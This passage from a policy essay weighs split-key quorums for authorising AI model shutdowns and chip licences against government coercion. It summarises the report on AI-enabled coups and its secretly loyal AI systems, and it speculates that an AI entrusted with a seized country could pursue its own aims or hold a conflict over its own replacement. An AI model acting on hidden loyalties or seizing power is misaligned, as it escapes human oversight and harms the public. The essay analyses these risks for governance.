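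The holders could check the repaired model's fingerprint, the developer's explanation and an independent test. The company's servers could then block any version with a different fingerprint. Like the shutdown, this would not affect copies on computers the company does not control.

If only some customers get the model back at first, whoever chooses them has a new power, as Lutnick did when he restored Mythos 5 to a list of organizations. A staged restart can be sensible, but the holders should approve a rule for it, such as hospitals and utilities first, rather than a list of names. Otherwise an official who could no longer stop a model alone could still decide who could use it.

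## Can split keys hold against a government that wants full control?

A determined government can fire key holders, jail them or repeal the law that gave them their keys. Split keys can't prevent any of that, but they can force the government to involve more people, take longer and act in public. How much protection this gives depends largely on where the holders live and who can dismiss them.

### Firing the key holders

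Until June 2026, the obvious way to protect American key holders was to copy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. Congress had also barred presidents from firing them except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

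President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without giving any of those reasons. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on June 29, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the firing by 6 to 3 and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that subordinates who use the president's power must be "subject to removal by him", so that they answer to the president and the president answers to the people. Much the same accountability argument favors giving one official the power to shut down AI. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into a license to defy them, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

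Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the Court ruled only on the FTC and that the long-term effect is hard to predict. The law firm Jones Day (2026) interprets the general rule as letting a president remove any principal officer at will, including commission members. A board that could order companies to shut down AI models would enforce a law much as the FTC does, so its designers should assume that a president could fire every member.

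Staggered terms do little without protection from dismissal. Suppose seven key holders serve seven-year terms and one seat opens each year. A new president would normally need five years to fill the five seats required to extend a shutdown under the seven-holder rule, but one who can fire holders could start replacing them on the first day. A limit on how many holders can come from one party doesn't help much either. After Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, he left their seats vacant, so only Republicans remained.

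The rule should therefore require a fixed number of signatures, however many seats are empty. If a five-member board always needs three, a president who fires two opponents still has to persuade all three remaining members, rather than the two who would be enough if the rule required only a majority of members in office. But if chips need regular operating licenses, a fixed number means a president could stop all the chips by firing three of the five holders, taking their signing devices and leaving the seats empty.

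Few federal officials are outside the president's control. Roberts mentioned the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as offices that may not exercise executive power, and the Court let a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, keep her job while she challenges her dismissal. Still, the Federal Reserve couldn't hold a key, since Jones Day reports that Congress may not give it powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Congress can't simply give keys to its own leaders either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that legislators may overrule an executive decision only by passing a law.

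Federal judges are probably the best American candidates. A president can't fire them, and they already approve search warrants and wiretaps in advance, so requiring a judge's signature on a shutdown order would not be a big change. Giving judges permanent seats on a board that manages AI would be harder to defend.

### Holders beyond one government's reach

Instead of replacing a key holder, a government could frighten them into signing. It could threaten to prosecute the holder or a relative, or get a court to order the holder to sign or face jail. Placing the holders in several countries limits how many of them one government can pressure this way.

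A split-key scheme is safe from a government only if the holders within the government's reach are too few either to authorize an act or to block one. Under a k-of-n rule, authorizing takes k holders and blocking takes n - k + 1, so the safe limit is the smaller of k - 1 and n - k.

| Rule | Most holders within one government's reach | Fewest governments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
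| 4 of 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 3 |

The table counts governments because several key holders in one country can easily end up voting as one. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each state divide its votes among independent representatives, but they expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc.

Placing key holders abroad helps less against a powerful country. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, which sits in The Hague. Two allied governments could also combine the key holders within their reach, and under a 3-of-5 rule they would need only three to authorize anything.

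Governments may not want foreign key holders in any case. Congress is very unlikely to let a Canadian or Dutch judge veto an American shutdown of an American company's model. Foreign key holders are easier to justify for rules that apply to chips everywhere, since those rules already affect other countries.

A public log of signatures would make coercion more awkward. It would show, for example, if three holders reversed themselves in the week after a colleague's arrest, though it couldn't show that anyone had threatened them. If holders also had to give reasons, a frightened holder would have to invent some, and journalists could compare those with the holder's earlier writing.

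### Changing the law or seizing a data center

A government with a majority in the legislature could abolish the quorum and give its powers to one minister. It could also declare an emergency or, more simply, send police to turn off the power at a data center on its own territory, which no arrangement of keys can prevent.

A government would find it harder to use force to keep AI running. Suppose it seizes a data center whose chips need a new license every three days, and some of the key holders live abroad. Those holders could refuse to sign the next license, and the chips would stop within three days. The government could look for chips that don't need licenses, but that would take time and might attract attention. This protection is hypothetical for now.

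So split keys are better at keeping a government from using AI than at protecting a company from a shutdown. Against shutdowns, they help mainly when an official wants to act quickly and quietly. Commerce Secretary Lutnick needed only a letter to get Anthropic's models switched off. If an order without a quorum had been legally void, he would have needed a new law or visible force, and more people would have had a chance to refuse.

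Whether the delay is useful depends on who has control in the meantime. The Supreme Court decided Slaughter's case 15 months after Trump fired her, and by then the commission had no Democrats. Cook, however, kept her seat at the Federal Reserve while her lawsuit continued. A statute could similarly let a dismissed key holder keep signing until a court ruled, though after *Slaughter* the courts might strike down that protection for anyone who exercises executive power.

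Publicity also works only if the people it reaches can act on it. A government that openly breaks the quorum rule could lose in court or at the polls if the country has independent courts and a contested election next year. That risk is much smaller where the ruling party controls the courts and the press.

### Who tells the key holders what is happening?

Key holders who are free to refuse may still approve whatever the government brings them, because they have no other source of information. Some details of an AI training run are sensitive, as Sastry and colleagues note, so somebody has to decide what the holders may see. If the agency asking for their approval makes that decision, it can leave out the facts that would make them refuse.

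Even judges with lifetime tenure can approve requests that contain significant errors. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI asked a special surveillance court four times for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and the court approved every request. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The court heard only the government's side, so having more judges read the same files might not have helped.

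Key holders therefore need technical staff whom they choose and pay from a budget that the agency can't cut. The staff should be able to test the model and question the company directly. In June, such staff could have checked the disputed jailbreak themselves.

Security clearances are a weak point. The executive branch grants them and can withdraw them, so an administration could leave a skeptical key holder in office but unable to read the classified evidence. One answer is to let holders refuse any order whose evidence their staff can't examine. For a short emergency stop, they might accept a summary and demand the full evidence before agreeing to an extension.

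Requiring key holders to publish their reasons would also leave a record to review if the evidence later proved false. Holders could send any secret material to a court or a legislative committee instead of publishing it.

Sastry and colleagues recommend further safeguards, including whistleblower protection, judicial review, public reports and an inspector general inside the regulator. The inspector general may be the least reliable of these against a president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night. An employee who can safely take evidence to a court is harder to silence in advance, because nobody knows which employee will come forward.

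### Coups that need very few people

All these protections assume that a government needs people to carry out its orders. Soldiers can refuse to cooperate, as several Soviet commanders reportedly did in the 1991 coup, and clerks can deliberately lose paperwork. Even dictators depend on others, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, but a dictator with a loyal army and police force of drones and robots might not.

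In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company could build systems that seem to serve their buyers but are secretly loyal to the company's leader. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and develop weapons better than anyone else. Davidson also discusses the report in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

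Their recommendations distribute control in several places. AI developers should write rules against using their systems for a coup, enforce them even against their own leaders, check their models for secret loyalties and share access to the best ones. Governments should set limits on their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would work somewhat like a quorum, because one company's secretly loyal model couldn't control the whole army.

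Split keys could restore some of a government's dependence on other people, which AI removes. Aarne and Petrie observe that whoever controls the AI in a largely automated military effectively controls the country, so hardware guarantees could help keep the military under democratic, civilian control. For example, changing whom a military AI obeys could require signatures from the defense ministry, the courts and the armed forces. Such changes should be rare and can usually wait for signatures, but the quorum couldn't approve every order in a battle. A president might also object to sharing command of the armed forces at all.

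Split keys would do less against the other two dangers. Key holders can't detect a secret loyalty from a model's fingerprint, so their approval would only be as good as the tests behind it. They also might not learn that a few executives were using a powerful model inside their own company to plan a takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds economic routes to power that require no coup and would also need no quorum, such as filing patents on a vast scale or using a temporary lead to shape regulations.

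*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) urges more caution about such scenarios and warns that spreading AI widely isn't automatically safe. It argues that concentrated power alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one should explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That demand is fair, and Davidson and his co-authors partly meet it, since their scenario removes one of the oldest means of correction, soldiers who refuse orders. They can't show how soon it will be possible to replace those soldiers, or whether courts, voters and other states would respond first.

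A coup of this kind might not even leave a person in control of the country. To have an AI seize the country, the plotter would have to trust it with enormous power after getting rid of most of the people who could check its work. An AI with aims of its own might use that opportunity to pursue them.

### Should an AI hold a key?

An AI key holder would never be asleep when an emergency began, could read thousands of pages of evidence in minutes, and would have no family to threaten. It could also review 23,000 license requests per second and give each one more attention than a judge could.

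However, whoever trains or updates the AI could change its vote. If three of five key holders were copies of the same model, its supplier might be able to reach a quorum without the other two. An AI could also have a conflict of interest if the order concerned a related model or its own replacement. An AI's approval should therefore not count toward a quorum for any serious power, at least until people can test AI systems' loyalties much more reliably.

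Key holders who rely too heavily on an AI adviser may stop fewer bad orders than they would without it. If three holders must all sign and each independently spots 75% of bad orders, only 1.6% get through. If all three follow one AI adviser that spots 90%, 10% get through, about six times as many, even though the adviser is better at spotting bad orders than any one holder.

The holders could avoid much of this by writing down a provisional decision before they see the AI's advice and by using advisers from different suppliers. An AI could advise the holders, and an AI monitor could wake them at night and tell them where to look, without either having a key.

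### A cartel with a switch

The replies so far cover how to divide the power, on the assumption that someone should have it. Decentralists, who want control of AI spread among many people, companies and countries, object that a worldwide AI switch would be dangerous in any group's hands.

Their first argument is that a k-of-n rule protects key holders from one another but does not protect anyone without a key. If the United States, China and the European Union shared control of every advanced AI chip, they would be a cartel even if every decision needed all three signatures. They would quarrel about many things but might easily agree that no other country should catch up.

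The second argument is that building the switch gives a future tyrant something to capture. Today, someone who wanted to control the world's AI chips would first have to get a control mechanism into millions of them. Once the mechanism exists, they would only have to capture a quorum. The switch might last for decades, so even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of capture were 1% each year, the total chance over 50 years would be about 40%.

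People who lose access to a service in one country can often find it in another, but they couldn't escape a worldwide switch that applied to every chip. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that putting all the power over AI into one organization would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". He described how Russian police already let protests happen, use surveillance cameras and facial recognition to identify the people who took part, and arrive at their doors days or months later.

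Buterin thinks this fear extends beyond libertarians. Many people might accept their own government controlling the world's AI, but far fewer would accept control by a major government picked at random. They also have historical reasons to worry. Sastry and colleagues list suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality, poor economic decisions and poor use of knowledge among the results of centralizing power.

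In the same interview, Buterin gave the standard case for central control, which is that it could reduce the pressure to race and would let somebody press a kill switch if the world ever needed one. He also doubted that a balance among many AI systems would last. If every system grows at the same percentage rate, the leader's proportional lead stays the same, but if more capable systems also improve faster, the lead widens. For example, if one system starts 11% ahead of another and each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its ability, the leader will be more than twice as capable as its rival by the time it is ten times as capable as it was at the start.

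Under Buterin's 2025 plan, industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and the signatures would work on all the chips or none. This partly answers the cartel objection, because members couldn't stop everyone else's chips without stopping their own. Somebody could still capture all three bodies or threaten a pause to extort concessions.

### If governments would build it anyway

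Aarne and Petrie reply that governments are unlikely to adopt shared chip controls unless they come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. If they do, they will probably impose some kind of oversight with or without shared controls. On this view, the choice is between powers that one government holds alone and powers that several parties hold under published rules. Shared controls could also reveal less about what chip owners are doing than the reports and inspections governments might otherwise demand.

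Lutnick's letter in June supports the prediction that governments will act, since he had neither special chips nor a statute written for AI shutdowns. But the argument is limited because the letter worked only on an American company that obeyed. A hardware switch could reach chips in countries where his letter would have had no force, including chips whose owners would have ignored it.

Much therefore depends on whether the power already exists. Requiring a judge's signature before a secretary can shut down a model restricts an official who can otherwise act alone. Putting a remote switch into every AI chip creates a new power, and dividing the keys only limits the damage it can do. A decentralist could consistently support the signature requirement and oppose the switch.

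States could also choose to verify how owners use their chips without controlling the chips. Aarne and Petrie argue that this would give a government little new power to abuse, because a chip's owner would know what information the government wanted and could refuse an unlawful demand. For agreements that do enforce rules, they suggest writing limits into national laws or even constitutions, so that governments could use the system only against genuine threats to international security. A government that ignored its constitution could ignore those limits too, but it would still need the other signers' help to change the chips' rules.

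### Computing that no quorum can take away

The strongest limit would be a baseline ruleset that guarantees access to a certain amount of computing power and that no quorum could override. Aarne and Petrie suggest setting that amount at roughly what criminals could get from consumer hardware anyway. The guarantee would then add little danger, and no quorum could censor small AI models everywhere.

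A simpler protection is to keep the controls out of ordinary computers, which Aarne and Petrie also recommend. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of the most advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Their share will have grown since then, but a law could still exempt phones and home computers. Sastry and colleagues warn that the distinction may become less clear if people learn to train powerful models by linking many consumer chips together.

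Setting the baseline permanently is difficult. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then after three years a fixed allowance will do what would take 27 times as much computation today. Cautious governments would therefore want a very small initial allowance, while decentralists would want one large enough to be useful immediately. If the governments kept the right to reduce the allowance later, it would no longer be guaranteed.

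Even a generous baseline would mainly protect modest uses. A newspaper could keep using a small model to search documents after the government turned against the paper. But an opposition party that needed the most capable models to compete with the government's would still depend on the key holders.
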